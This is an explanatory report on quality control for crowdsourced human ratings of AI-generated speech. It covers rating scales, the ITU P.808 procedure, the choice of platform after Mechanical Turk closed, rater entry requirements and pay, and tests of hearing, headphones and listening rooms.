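# Quality control for crowdsourced human ratings of AI speech

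## What raters are asked to do, and how online listening differs from a laboratory

In a crowdsourced listening test, people hired over the internet play short recordings on their own devices and judge what they hear. Companies and researchers run these tests to learn how people perceive the speech their systems produce. The recordings are called clips, and the people paid to judge them are called raters, though many researchers write "listener" or "annotator" instead. Raters work through clips in small batches, and a finished batch is called a submission. Most published studies found their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that closed on 30 September 2026. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, is among the platforms that remain.

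Programs that predict listeners' scores cost almost nothing to run, but they can be poor substitutes for paid raters. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of translated speech. Two popular predictors of speech quality had correlations with the human ratings near or below zero. The comparison covered only four or five systems at a time, so any single correlation is uncertain, but the pattern held across dubbed dialogue, podcasts and medical conversations.

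Experimenters never meet the people who give crowdsourced ratings. Some raters cannot hear well, some listen in noisy rooms, and some click through without listening. Quality control is what an experimenter does about these problems before, during and after the rating.

### What raters listen to

The simplest item to rate is a sentence read aloud by a text-to-speech system. The system didn't write the sentence, so the rater judges only the delivery, including whether the voice sounds human, whether the stress falls in the right place, and whether there are clicks or gaps. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a large comparison of voice systems, rates delivery on separate scales for acting, expressiveness, consistency of the speaker's identity and acoustic quality. At least three raters judged each clip, in random order, without seeing which company or model had produced it.

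A voice assistant's reply is harder to judge, because the system chooses the words as well as the sound. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores such replies on meaning, on tone and emotion, and on how well the system takes account of background sounds. An assistant that answers a frightened caller correctly in a cheerful voice would do well on meaning and badly on tone. The rater also has to hear what the user said to make sense of the reply.

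Raters of spoken translations need to understand both languages. Koudounas and colleagues had three native speakers of the target language, all with business-level English, listen to the original and the translation of each clip. They rated translation quality, naturalness, similarity to the original speaker's voice and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). They also answered questions specific to the setting, such as ones about trust for the medical dialogues. These raters were paid professionals and volunteer researchers. Anyone running the same test with a crowd would have to find bilingual raters and verify their language skills.

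### The rating formats

Most studies use a five-point scale. The rater hears one clip and answers a question such as "How natural does this voice sound?", from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). This is called absolute category rating. The average of the answers is the mean opinion score, or MOS. For example, if eight raters give a clip 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 5 and 3, its MOS is 4.0. Averaging over all the clips of one system gives the system's MOS, which is much steadier than the MOS of any single clip.

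An engineer cannot tell from one scale what went wrong, so some tests use several. Naderi, Cutler and Ristea (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, have raters score every clip for noisiness, loudness, discontinuity, reverberation and coloration (an unnatural tint to the sound), then for the speech signal and for overall quality. Because terms like "coloration" mean little to untrained listeners, the researchers played examples of each fault to participants in preliminary studies and asked for three adjectives that described it. They printed the most common answers under the ends of the scale, such as "thin" and "muffled" under "colored".

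The five-point scale cannot show small differences between excellent voices, so two may both score about 4.5 even when one is slightly better. Lechler and Balić (2025) report this saturation for high-quality speech systems in *MUSHRA-1S*.

Paired comparison avoids the problem by asking raters to compare two clips. A typical question is "Which sounds more natural, A or B, and by how much?" In *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic speech, the answers range from −3 (A is much worse) to +3 (A is much better). Du and colleagues use a simpler version for assistants' replies. The rater hears the user's side of the conversation and two anonymous responses, picks the better one and gives a short reason.

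They then turn the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every model starts at 1000. Before a comparison, model A's expected score is E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the models' current ratings. Afterwards, A's rating changes by 4 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Between two models at 1000, E is 0.5 and the winner gains 2 points. A model at 1100 gains only about 1.4 points if it beats one at 1000, and drops about 2.6 if it loses. The method's drawback is the number of possible pairs, 45 for ten systems, which is one reason Du and colleagues mostly match models whose ratings are already close.

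A MUSHRA test ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor") presents several versions of the same recording together, each with a slider from 0 to 100. The rater is asked roughly, "Compared with the original, how good is each of these?" One version is the unlabelled original, called the hidden reference, and others, called anchors, are deliberately degraded. The format comes from *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a standard from the radio arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-R), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its standard anchors are copies of the original with all frequencies above 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz removed, which makes them sound muffled. The reference and anchors give raters fixed points for the two ends of the scale, and they let the experimenter identify raters who score a muffled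 copy above the original.

ITU-R designed MUSHRA for experienced listeners and warns that a test may be invalid if most scores fall between 80 and 100, with untrained listeners as one likely cause. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, simplified the test for crowdsourced raters. They advise at most 6 versions at a time, where the expert test allows 12, and their clips averaged 6.4 seconds, while ITU-R recommends about 10. In a pilot, raters struggled to compare a muffled anchor with speech compression artefacts, so the final test used a heavily compressed clip as the anchor instead. Lechler and Balić later had each rater score one system at a time against a fixed reference and anchor, and the results came closer to those of standard MUSHRA than five-point ratings did.

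The last format is pass or fail against a written criterion, such as "Does the reply acknowledge that the caller sounds upset?" It suits assistants' replies, where much of what matters is whether the system did a particular thing. Du and colleagues write 7 to 9 such criteria for each reply and report the share it meets. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue graded by a language model, counts a reply as a success only if it meets every criterion, and also reports the average share met. The two scores can differ widely. A system that meets seven of eight criteria in every reply has an average share of 87.5% and a pass rate of zero.

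None of these formats is limited to one kind of speech, and the question can change what a format measures. *Ready to Speak* (2026) used MUSHRA on Prolific to compare the wording of assistants' replies. The same synthetic voice read every version, and the hidden reference was the best answer instead of the cleanest recording. Although raters used the sliders of an audio test, their scores describe how well a text works when spoken aloud, not sound quality.

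### What the laboratory controls

In a traditional listening test, the participant sits in a quiet room and wears headphones that the experimenter has chosen and calibrated. Staff test the participant's hearing beforehand, explain the task, answer questions and can see when they have stopped trying.

Online, the experimenter controls none of this. *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), a technical report from ITU-T, the ITU's standardization arm, describes the consequences. The least obvious is that many people with a mild or even moderate hearing loss do not know they have one, so asking raters about their hearing is not enough. Raters' sound cards and headphones vary and are uncalibrated. More than 80% of raters work mainly at home, where there may be noise, echo, phone calls and other windows open on the screen. And with no supervisor present, nobody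 corrects a rater who misreads an instruction.

Online sessions are also shorter, at 5 to 15 minutes, so a rater usually hears only a small part of the clips, while a laboratory participant may hear most of them. If one system's clips happen to go to a few strict raters, that system looks worse than it is. ITU-T suggests either assigning raters to balanced sets of clips, so that every rater hears every kind of degradation, or paying a bonus to those who rate at least half of the material. Online tests also need many submissions. For example, 20 batches of clips with 24 raters per batch require 480.

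These differences affect scores. ITU-T cites studies in which raters on mobile phones gave telephone-bandwidth speech lower marks than laboratory participants did. Laboratory scores may not always be the right ones when the two disagree, because people use voice assistants in kitchens and through cheap earphones, and a crowd listens under much the same conditions. A crowd is also faster and far cheaper, which may be reason enough for a company that changes its model every week to use one.

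### P.800 and P.808

Two ITU-T standards describe how to run these tests for speech. P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), covers laboratory tests and is still in force. Its title reflects its origin in telephone engineering. P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (June 2021), covers online tests and replaced a first version from June 2018. It presents the online method as a complement to laboratory testing, not a substitute for it.

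P.808 divides the rater's work into three jobs: qualification, training and rating. Naderi and Cutler turned the standard into free software and merged the jobs into a single task, which made data collection four to five times faster (*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, 2020). The software records what a rater has passed and repeats the room and training tests only after a set time.

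1. **Qualification.** The rater answers questions about language, hearing and listening device, and types in digits spoken over noise as a hearing test.
2. **Device and room.** The rater shows that both earpieces work and picks the better-sounding clip in each of four pairs, which is hard to do in a noisy room.
3. **Training.** The rater sets a comfortable volume and scores a few sample clips that cover the whole range from worst to best, without hearing which is which.
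4. **Rating.** The rater scores about ten clips, among which the experimenter has hidden a control clip of known quality and an attention check (ITU documents call it a trapping question), where a voice tells the rater which answer to choose.
5. **Data screening.** The experimenter discards submissions that fail the checks or in which the ratings barely vary.
6. **Scoring.** The experimenter calculates the MOS of each clip and each system, with the number of ratings behind it and a confidence interval.

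The software, now called the *P.808 Toolkit*, also covers ratings against a reference, side-by-side comparison and speech in background noise. Its developers built it to run inside Mechanical Turk, so anyone who wants to use it today must move it to another platform.

### Checking the crowd against the laboratory

Naderi and Cutler tested their software on 200 English recordings that a laboratory had already rated. The recordings covered 50 conditions, each a particular way of degrading the speech. The laboratory had collected 96 votes per condition, and the crowd supplied about 260 valid ones. To match the laboratory's number, the researchers drew 96 crowd votes per condition at random and calculated the MOS values, repeating this ten times.

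On average, the crowd's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.954 with the laboratory's, where 1 means a perfect rising linear relationship. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the conditions, was 0.923. Crowd and laboratory scores typically differed by 0.237 points on the five-point scale, or 0.214 after a linear correction for overall differences in how the two groups used the scale.

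This was good evidence in 2020 that a screened crowd could replace a laboratory for rating that kind of speech. The recordings came from tests of G.729, a codec (a method of compressing speech) for narrowband telephone calls, under various transmission faults. Generative speech has different faults. It may stress the wrong word or pause where no person would, even when the audio has no noise or distortion. High correlations are also easier to get when quality varies widely, as it probably did across 50 degraded telephone conditions. Current synthetic voices score close together near the top of the scale, so the 0.954 correlation doesn't show how well a crowd could tell two of them apart.

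### Reliability and validity

Suppose twenty raters score a synthetic speech clip that has a faint high-pitched hiss, and all of them listen through laptop speakers that do not reproduce the hiss. All twenty give the clip a 5. A month later, another twenty raters with the same kind of laptop do the same. The ratings are reliable, since different raters agree and a repeat gives the same result, but they are not valid measures of the clip's quality, because none of the raters could hear its main fault.

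Lechler and colleagues found a milder case in real data. They ran the same MUSHRA test, with 40 recordings and four codecs, two of them AI-based, on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and repeated both runs several months later. In-house experts rated the same clips in a quiet room with wired headphones. The two runs correlated at 0.99 on Mechanical Turk and 0.98 on Prolific, so the platforms were about equally repeatable. Correlation with the experts was 0.95 in both Prolific runs but only 0.89 and 0.90 on Mechanical Turk, where scores were compressed towards the top of the scale. Both crowds ranked the codecs in the same order as the experts, so either platform would have identified the best codec, but Prolific would have been better for a developer who needed the actual scores.

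Expert ratings can be a poor test of whether crowd ratings are valid. When Naderi and colleagues had a crowd rate coloration, the average ratings for each system correlated at about 0.89 to 0.96 between runs. On a smaller set of clips, the crowd's correlation with experts was only 0.487. But the experts also agreed poorly with one another on coloration, reaching 0.267 on an agreement coefficient where 1 is perfect, so the low correlation may not be another case of the laptop problem. It is weak evidence against the crowd's ratings, though it doesn't show that they were right.

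## Choosing a platform and setting entry requirements

Whether a crowd's ratings are valid depends partly on who is in the crowd. Experimenters influence this early on, when they choose a platform and set the requirements people must meet before accepting the task. The choice of platforms changed in 2026, when Mechanical Turk closed.

### How a crowdsourcing marketplace works

On Mechanical Turk, a "requester" posted a task with a price, and any eligible worker could accept and complete it. The requester then approved or rejected the work without Amazon's involvement. Requesters paid only for approved work, so a rejected worker got no pay. Under the policy in Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), work counted as approved if the requester made no decision within 30 days. Workers who couldn't do a task properly could return it without harming their rating.

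The approval rate is the share of a worker's submissions that requesters have approved, and it serves as a reputation score. A worker with 196 approvals out of 200 has a rate of 98%. One more rejection lowers it to 97.5%, and the worker may lose access to every task that requires 98%, so a rejection can cost the worker far more than the pay for that task.

By default, every active worker could take every task. Requesters restricted access by using "qualifications", which are attributes attached to a worker's account. The ready-made qualifications listed in Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* included approval rate, number of approved tasks, location, and "Masters" status, which Amazon awarded to some workers and charged requesters extra to use. Requesters could also write their own test and admit only the workers who passed.

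### How Mechanical Turk became the default, and how it ended

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. Its documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that figure was never a recent count of active workers, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

Speech researchers built their tools around Mechanical Turk. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) covers two of them. CrowdMOS, from 2011, is software for running mean opinion score tests on Mechanical Turk. The Crowdsourced Modified Rhyme Test measures whether listeners can make out words, and its inventors found it cheaper and more repeatable than the laboratory version, with comparable results. In 2020, Naderi and Cutler released their P.808 software, which let teams follow the international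 standard on Mechanical Turk without writing their own code. That convenience probably kept researchers on the platform as much as the size of its workforce did.

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*). On 25 August it announced that the marketplace would close on 30 September, and the only reason it gave was "an assessment". Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, said the platform had been declining for years as workers left for its rivals. Requesters can see their transaction history until 28 January 2027, so anyone who needs payment records from an old listening test will need to download them before then.

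### Where listening tests can run now

Prolific is the obvious replacement, and recent speech studies already use it. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) ran its tests in Gorilla, a tool for online experiments, and recruited listeners through Prolific. It followed the quality controls in P.808, and the first of its two experiments had 455 listeners and 13,649 judgements after exclusions. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) used a custom web interface linked to Prolific. The software verifies the attention checks, pays participants and rejects submissions automatically. This saves a lot of work, but a badly recorded attention check could cost honest raters their pay before anyone notices.

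The *P.808 Toolkit* does not seem to have moved off Mechanical Turk. In June 2026 OpenTrain AI, a site that lists research code, recorded recent changes to the toolkit but still described it as software for Mechanical Turk. No Prolific version appears to have come out since. P.808 itself is a set of procedures that doesn't depend on any platform, so researchers who use Prolific mainly lose the convenience of the toolkit.

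CloudResearch, which sold a popular add-on for Mechanical Turk, retired it the day the marketplace closed and now promotes its own panel. The page for CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) shows a Mechanical Turk survey template that needs changes to 2 of its 23 lines. The toolkit's templates might move there fairly easily, although none of the company's examples is a listening test. CloudResearch also cites two academic comparisons in which its participants did very well. These appear to concern survey answers, and participants who do well on surveys may not have good headphones.

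A change of platform may need university review. Purdue University (2026) lets researchers with exempt studies switch from Mechanical Turk to Prolific without filing a modification, but only if nothing else changes. Raising the pay or recruiting a different population would require a modification.

### Does the platform change the scores?

The most direct evidence is the repeated MUSHRA test by Lechler and colleagues, in which scores from Prolific raters were closer to the experts' scores than those from Mechanical Turk raters. The experts gave 4 to 6 votes per clip.

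| Tests compared | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and Prolific, either run | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and Mechanical Turk, first run | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Experts and Mechanical Turk, second run | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| First and second Prolific runs | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| First and second Mechanical Turk runs | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Prolific's lead is clear on the Pearson measure and small on the Spearman measure. The two crowds ranked the clips in nearly the same order and differed mainly in how far apart they scored them. Mechanical Turk's scores were compressed by a ceiling effect. For example, if experts give two codecs 60 and 85 and a crowd gives them 78 and 90, the order is right, but the gap shrinks from 25 points to 12. Mechanical Turk's averages differed most from the experts' for codecs of middling quality.

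Scores also stabilized with fewer ratings on Prolific, after about 15 responses per item compared with about 25 on Mechanical Turk. If one response covers all the versions of a recording, a test with 40 recordings needs 600 responses on Prolific and 1,000 on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk is then cheaper only if a response there costs less than 60% of the Prolific price.

The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the platform. Both crowds needed a success rate above 97% and at least 100 completed tasks, but the researchers also required Prolific raters to have English as a first language, no hearing difficulties and no cochlear implant. These filters could explain the better scores, though there are reasons to doubt that they explain everything. Raters on both platforms had to pass the same hearing test with digits in noise, and Lechler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which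 listening to a foreign language made no significant difference to ratings of codec faults. Differences between the people who sign up for each platform seem a likelier cause. Still, this is one test of four codecs in English, and applying identical filters to both crowds would have made the comparison cleaner.

A company that tracked its voices on Mechanical Turk for years should not chart new Prolific scores alongside the old ones. The new crowd may use the scale differently, so a ten-point drop could come from the change of raters rather than a worse voice. The safe approach is to have the new crowd rate some of the old clips again and measure the shift. Lechler and colleagues merge separate tests by lining up the reference and the anchor, but that would not be enough here because the drift was largest between those two points.

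### What each entry requirement can establish

A high approval rate means that past requesters rarely rejected a worker's answers, but they may not have checked them. If only one requester in fifty checks answers, and the rest approve everything or let it be approved automatically after 30 days, a worker who clicks at random would still have an approval rate of about 98%. The rate also doesn't show whether a person or an AI tool did the work.

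The approval-rate filter also failed to screen out new workers with poor records. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, workers with fewer than 100 submissions had an approval rate of 100%, so someone with 40 rejections out of 99 would have passed any threshold. Amazon advised requesters to also require more than 100 approved tasks. Its documentation is inconsistent about which submissions the rate covered. *QualificationRequirement* defines it over all of a worker's submissions, and *Selecting eligible workers* over submissions to the requester who sets the filter. On the second definition, the filter would have been almost useless to a small laboratory, because nearly every worker would be new to it and show 100%. CloudResearch's *Selecting Worker Requirements* supports the first definition, which is also how researchers have generally understood the filter.

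The number of approved tasks measures a worker's experience on the platform, but not their experience of listening. Labelling 10,000 images does not teach a worker to hear compression faults. A high threshold also favours people who treat the platform almost as a job, since 10,000 tasks at one minute each take about 167 hours.

Amazon gave Masters status to workers who had done well over thousands of tasks, but it never published the exact criteria. CloudResearch found no evidence that Masters were worth the extra 5% fee for basic surveys, and warned that the requirement slowed data collection because most workers didn't have the status. CloudResearch sold competing ways to select workers, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Masters status ended when the marketplace closed, so later studies can't reproduce the requirement.

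The country filter used the address that workers gave when they opened their accounts. Country filters often stand in for language, but only roughly, since many residents of the United States are not native English speakers and many native speakers live elsewhere. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025), a study of whether voice assistants keep to a requested speaking style, admitted only workers in the United States to ensure familiarity with English. Some of its clips were meant to have an Indian English accent. American listeners can probably recognise the accent, but listeners in India would be better judges of whether it was convincing.

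Native language is harder to establish. Mechanical Turk had no ready-made language qualification, so requesters had to ask workers or test them. Prolific offers a filter based on participants' self-reports. In *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025) translated the P.808 test into German, Chinese and Japanese and ran it on Mechanical Turk. To screen for language, they only asked workers whether they were fluent and gave every instruction in the target language. In the first stage of testing, 82.3% of the English ratings passed the reliability checks, compared with 62.8% of the German, 41.1% of the Chinese and 28.9% of the Japanese.

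P.808 asks for at least eight valid ratings per clip, which at the first-stage rates means collecting about 10 in English and about 28 in Japanese. Sach and colleagues did not establish why the rates were so low. The attention checks were spoken in the target language, so workers who couldn't understand it would tend to fail, and a shortage of Japanese speakers on the platform would fit the numbers. Whether the experimenter needs native speakers depends on what raters are asked to judge. A rater can hear a crackle in any language, but judging whether the stress falls on the right word takes someone who knows the language well.

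Self-reported hearing is the weakest requirement because it misses everyone who is unaware of a hearing loss. It still screens out people who know they have one, and asking takes almost no time.

An experimenter can avoid relying on these indirect measures by first running a separate screening study that tests the skills the job needs. A platform's reputation score reflects conduct on unrelated tasks. In *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers*, only participants who had passed the screening could enter the rating study. Each could complete up to eight rating jobs, so the study needed one screening place for every eight rating places.

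### How widely the requirements vary

For *kNN Retrieval for Simple and Effective Zero-Shot Multi-speaker Text-to-Speech*, El Hajal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) had raters judge the naturalness of synthetic voices. Like Lin and colleagues, they required raters to have an approval rate above 98%, but the two studies' minimum numbers of approved tasks differed by a factor of a hundred.

| Study | Platform | Main entry requirements |
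|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Masters; approval above 98%; more than 10,000 approved tasks; United States |
| Du and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Masters; approval of 65% |
| El Hajal and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Approval above 98%; more than 100 approved tasks; native English speakers in the United States |
| Lechler and colleagues | Both | Success rate above 97%; at least 100 completed tasks; language and hearing filters on Prolific only |
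| *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* | Prolific | Approval of at least 99%; native English speakers in the United States; no reported hearing difficulties; computer, not phone |

Some differences in entry requirements matter less than they seem to. Du and colleagues' 65% approval threshold probably let in few workers whom a higher one would have kept out, because a worker good enough to become a Master was unlikely to have an approval rate that low. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues' three reputation filters overlapped heavily. Neither Lin and colleagues nor El Hajal and colleagues report testing their thresholds against looser or stricter ones, and both seem to have chosen them by convention.

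A reasonable starting point on the remaining platforms is a moderate approval rate, a minimum of about 100 approved tasks, and language and hearing filters where the question requires them. Very strict reputation filters shrink the pool of raters without testing their hearing. Lechler and colleagues recommend reporting every filter, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether two studies used comparable raters.

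### Pay

Mechanical Turk paid by the task, often a few cents. Kauffman (2026), who worked there full-time for years, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that a handful of institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines but the work was typically underpaid.

Pay for listening tests also varied widely. El Hajal and colleagues paid $0.50 for a two-minute task, or $15 an hour. Lin and colleagues paid $0.15 for a task with five clips, one of them an attention check, and set the price to meet minimum wage standards. At $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum when the study appeared, $0.15 covers about 74 seconds of work. The rate therefore met that minimum only if the clips were short enough for workers to play and rate each one in about 15 seconds.

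Paying by the task also rewards raters for rushing, and a price that is too low encourages them to skip the listening. At $0.15 per task, a rater who takes 150 seconds over the five clips earns $3.60 an hour, while one who finishes in 40 seconds earns $13.50.

Better pay would not have cost Lin and colleagues much. They needed three judgements on each of 720 clips, with four real clips per task, or 540 accepted tasks in total. These cost $81 before fees. At El Hajal and colleagues' price of $0.50 per task, they would have cost $270, still little compared with the cost of the researchers' time.

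### Who is missing from the pool

Entry requirements exclude some of the people a speech system will have to serve. *From the perspective of perceptual speech quality* (2025) reports two listening tests on Mechanical Turk, with 275 and 165 raters. Their average ages were 38.5 and 37.4, and the oldest raters were 74 and 67. All were native speakers of American English who lived in the United States and reported normal hearing. The tests included no children, people with known hearing loss or people who speak English as a second language.

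Raters on crowdsourcing platforms are not a random sample of the public. Kauffman, who began working on Mechanical Turk after an illness left her needing to work from home, describes a workforce that included single parents, carers and people with disabilities. These raters may be more careful than average because the income matters to them.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone comparing two codecs for faint distortion has good reason to exclude raters with hearing loss, who might miss it. The customer-service test asked listeners which voice they would prefer to talk to, and real callers include older people, people with hearing aids and people calling in their second language, most of them on a phone rather than a computer. Its results hold for native speakers with good hearing, but other callers may prefer a slower or clearer voice. To find out, a company should recruit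 those callers as a separate group and report their scores on their own. Adding a few of them to the main sample would make the average noisier without showing what they prefer.

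## Testing hearing, headphones and the listening room

A rater with a perfect approval record may still be listening through a laptop speaker in a noisy room. P.808 therefore has raters take short tests of their hearing, headphones and surroundings, then practise on a few samples, before their ratings count. All of these tests wrongly pass some raters and wrongly fail others, and some do so often.

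### The hearing test

Hearing clinics play tones at known volumes to find the faintest one a patient can detect. That doesn't work online, because the experimenter doesn't know how loud a rater's headphones are. *Web-based psychoacoustics*, a study of hearing experiments run over the internet, instead screened listeners with clearly audible sounds, as telephone hearing tests do.

The digits-in-noise test in the P.808 software takes the same approach. The rater hears three spoken digits with noise over them and types what they heard. Turning up the volume makes both the digits and the noise louder, so it does little to help someone who has trouble separating speech from noise, a common effect of hearing loss. Lechler and colleagues used six sets of three digits and admitted raters who got enough sets right. Random typing won't pass, since a guess at three digits is right about one time in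 a thousand.

A rater who fails the digit test may have a hearing loss, but a noisy room, a broken earphone or a weak grasp of spoken English would also produce wrong digits. For most listening tests the cause doesn't matter, because someone who can't make out the digits will probably judge speech clips poorly too. The experimenter can accurately tell the rater that they did not qualify for the study, but suggesting that they may have a hearing loss would be a guess.

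The test can also catch people who don't know they have a hearing loss. Wycisk, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II*, excluded everyone who reported a hearing loss from an online study and gave the rest a standard hearing questionnaire. Nine of the 211 people in the final sample gave answers that suggested at least a moderate loss.

### Headphone tests

Headphones block some of the noise around the rater. In *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, Naderi and Möller (2020) played street noise at 50 decibels in a laboratory and measured about 43 decibels at one ear and 39 at the other under a headset. Unlike loudspeakers, headphones also deliver the same sound wherever the rater sits.

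Asking raters to wear headphones isn't enough, so Woods, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Headphone screening to facilitate web-based auditory experiments*, devised a test. The listener hears three low tones and picks the quietest. One tone is 6 decibels quieter than the others. Another is a decoy, played at full strength but with its left and right channels in opposite phase. Over loudspeakers the two channels partly cancel before they reach the ears, so the decoy sounds faint and the listener picks it by mistake. Over headphones each ear gets its own channel, so nothing cancels. Listeners pass with five right answers out of six. In the laboratory, everyone with headphones passed, as did 18% of those with loudspeakers. On Mechanical Turk, only 65% passed, although the instructions had told everyone to use headphones.

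A rater can pass the test with a single earbud, or by sitting very close to one loudspeaker, because one channel is enough to hear which tone is quietest. *An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* (Milne, Bianco and colleagues, 2020) proposes a replacement that uses an illusion called Huggins pitch. One ear gets white noise, and the other gets the same noise with the phase flipped in a narrow band around 600 Hz. Neither channel contains a tone, but the brain compares the two and hears a faint one. Loudspeakers mix the channels in the air, so the tone usually disappears.

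In each of six trials, the rater hears three one-second bursts of noise and says which one contains the hidden tone. The test takes less than three minutes.

To find out how well it works, Milne and colleagues needed people who would honestly switch between headphones and loudspeakers when asked. They recruited 100, mainly through colleagues in hearing research, and each person took both tests on their own equipment, with headphones and with loudspeakers. Wycisk and colleagues later tried the Woods test on their 211 participants, 80 of whom said they were using headphones.

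| Test and pass mark | Checked by | Headphone users who passed | Loudspeaker users who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huggins pitch, 6 of 6 | Milne and colleagues | 81% | 20% |
| Huggins pitch, 5 of 6 | Milne and colleagues | 85% | 30% |
| Woods test, 6 of 6 | Milne and colleagues | 70% | 31% |
| Woods test, 5 of 6 | Milne and colleagues | 86% | 42% |
| Woods test, 6 of 6 | Wycisk and colleagues | 84% | 28% |
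| Woods test, 5 of 6 | Wycisk and colleagues | 92.5% | 42% |
| Both tests, 6 of 6 on each | Milne and colleagues | about 60% | about 7% |

Huggins pitch with a pass mark of six is the best single test in Milne and colleagues' comparison and the setting they recommend, but it is still far from reliable. The loudspeaker users who passed probably sat close to their loudspeakers and exactly between them, so that each ear received mostly one channel. Guessing does not explain their passes, since a guesser gets all six right only once in 729 attempts. Milne and colleagues regard their figures as a best case, because people who work on hearing may have better equipment and more patience than the average paid rater.

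Headphone users who failed the headphone test may have been in a noisy place or had a hearing impairment. Another likely cause is crosstalk, where a cheap sound card or headset leaks some of each channel into the other. Crosstalk would ruin a test of spatial audio but does almost no harm when both ears are meant to get the same signal, as with most synthetic speech. The headphone test will therefore reject some people who would have been good raters.

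Using both tests makes sense mainly when each ear has to receive its own signal. Milne and colleagues also tried pairing Huggins pitch with a different test, in which two tones 30 Hz apart sound rough over loudspeakers and smooth when each ear gets only one of them. This combination performed much like the first pair, letting few loudspeaker users through and turning away about 40% of headphone users.

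### What a pass is worth

The share of passing raters who are using headphones depends on how many of the raters tested were using them. Milne and colleagues gave the tests to 100 people on Prolific who had been clearly told to wear headphones. The scores looked like a mixture of about 60% headphone users and 40% loudspeaker users, although some of the 40% may have had poor headphones or a noisy room.

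Suppose 100 such raters take the Huggins test with a pass mark of six. About 49 of the 60 with headphones pass, and so do 8 of the 40 without. The experimenter keeps 57 raters, 86% of them on headphones, and rejects 11 people who were wearing headphones as instructed.

Headphone screening works much less well if nobody first asks participants to wear headphones. Wycisk and colleagues hid the purpose of their study and found that only 17.7% of 1,194 participants were using them. At that rate, about 14 headphone users and 16 loudspeaker users out of every 100 participants would pass the Huggins test, so more than half of the accepted raters would be on loudspeakers. Asking is free and probably improves the sample more than the choice between two headphone tests does.

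Wycisk and colleagues suggest a way to lose fewer honest raters. The experimenter first asks what people are listening on, without revealing which answer is wanted, and asks anyone who names something other than headphones to switch. Everyone then takes the headphone test, but the experimenter keeps those who said headphones at the start whatever they score, and uses the result only to accept or reject the others. This keeps the 19% of existing headphone users whom the Huggins test would wrongly reject, but it relies on raters not knowing which answer is wanted. That may hold for a one-off survey, but it seems unlikely to last on a platform where the same people see the same laboratory's listening tests every month.

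### Reading the browser's device list

A web page can also request a list of the audio devices connected to a rater's computer and search it for names that suggest a headset. Naderi and Cutler built this check into their software, using a browser feature designed for video calls. The check found a headset in 40.1% of sessions.

The experimenter can learn very little from the other 59.9%. The list leaves out many devices that have no microphone, so ordinary headphones plugged into a laptop may never appear. A match isn't proof either, because a headset can be connected but not worn. The device list did not significantly improve the consistency of the ratings, and using it to reject people would penalize those with plain headphones, including some expensive ones.

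### The room test

The room test came from an experiment on the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that people can reliably detect. Naderi and Möller added white noise at various strengths to clean German speech. Listeners heard the same sentence twice, once with the speech 50 decibels above the noise and once with a smaller margin, and chose the better version or said they heard no difference.

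The margin began at 35 decibels, a 15-decibel gap that is fairly easy to hear. The gap shrank by one decibel after two correct answers in a row and grew after a wrong answer. The procedure stopped after seven changes of direction or 45 trials, and the listener's threshold was the average margin at the last six changes. A listener with a threshold of 41 decibels had a just-noticeable difference of 9 decibels.

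Nineteen listeners with normal hearing took this test in silence and in simulated street noise, using three playback devices. The average threshold was 9.9 decibels in silence and 11.3 in noise. Loudspeakers gave the worst average, 12.4 decibels, compared with 9.3 for the participants' own headphones and 10.1 for the laboratory's. The difference between the two kinds of headphones could be due to chance. These results suggest that ordinary headphones are good enough for online testing.

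The full procedure takes about ten minutes, longer than many rating tasks. Naderi and Möller shortened it to four pairs with a fixed gap. They ran this version on Mechanical Turk with gaps of 10, 8 and 6 decibels, and let everyone rate speech clips whether or not they had passed. They then compared the ratings from people who passed and people who failed with laboratory scores for the same clips.

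Two settings separated the groups best. The lenient one had a 10-decibel gap and required one right answer out of four. Under it, 15% of submissions failed, and scores correlated with the laboratory's at 0.968 for those who passed and 0.751 for those who failed. The strict one had a 6-decibel gap and required three right answers. Under it, 61% failed, and the correlations were 0.980 for those who passed and 0.920 for those who failed.

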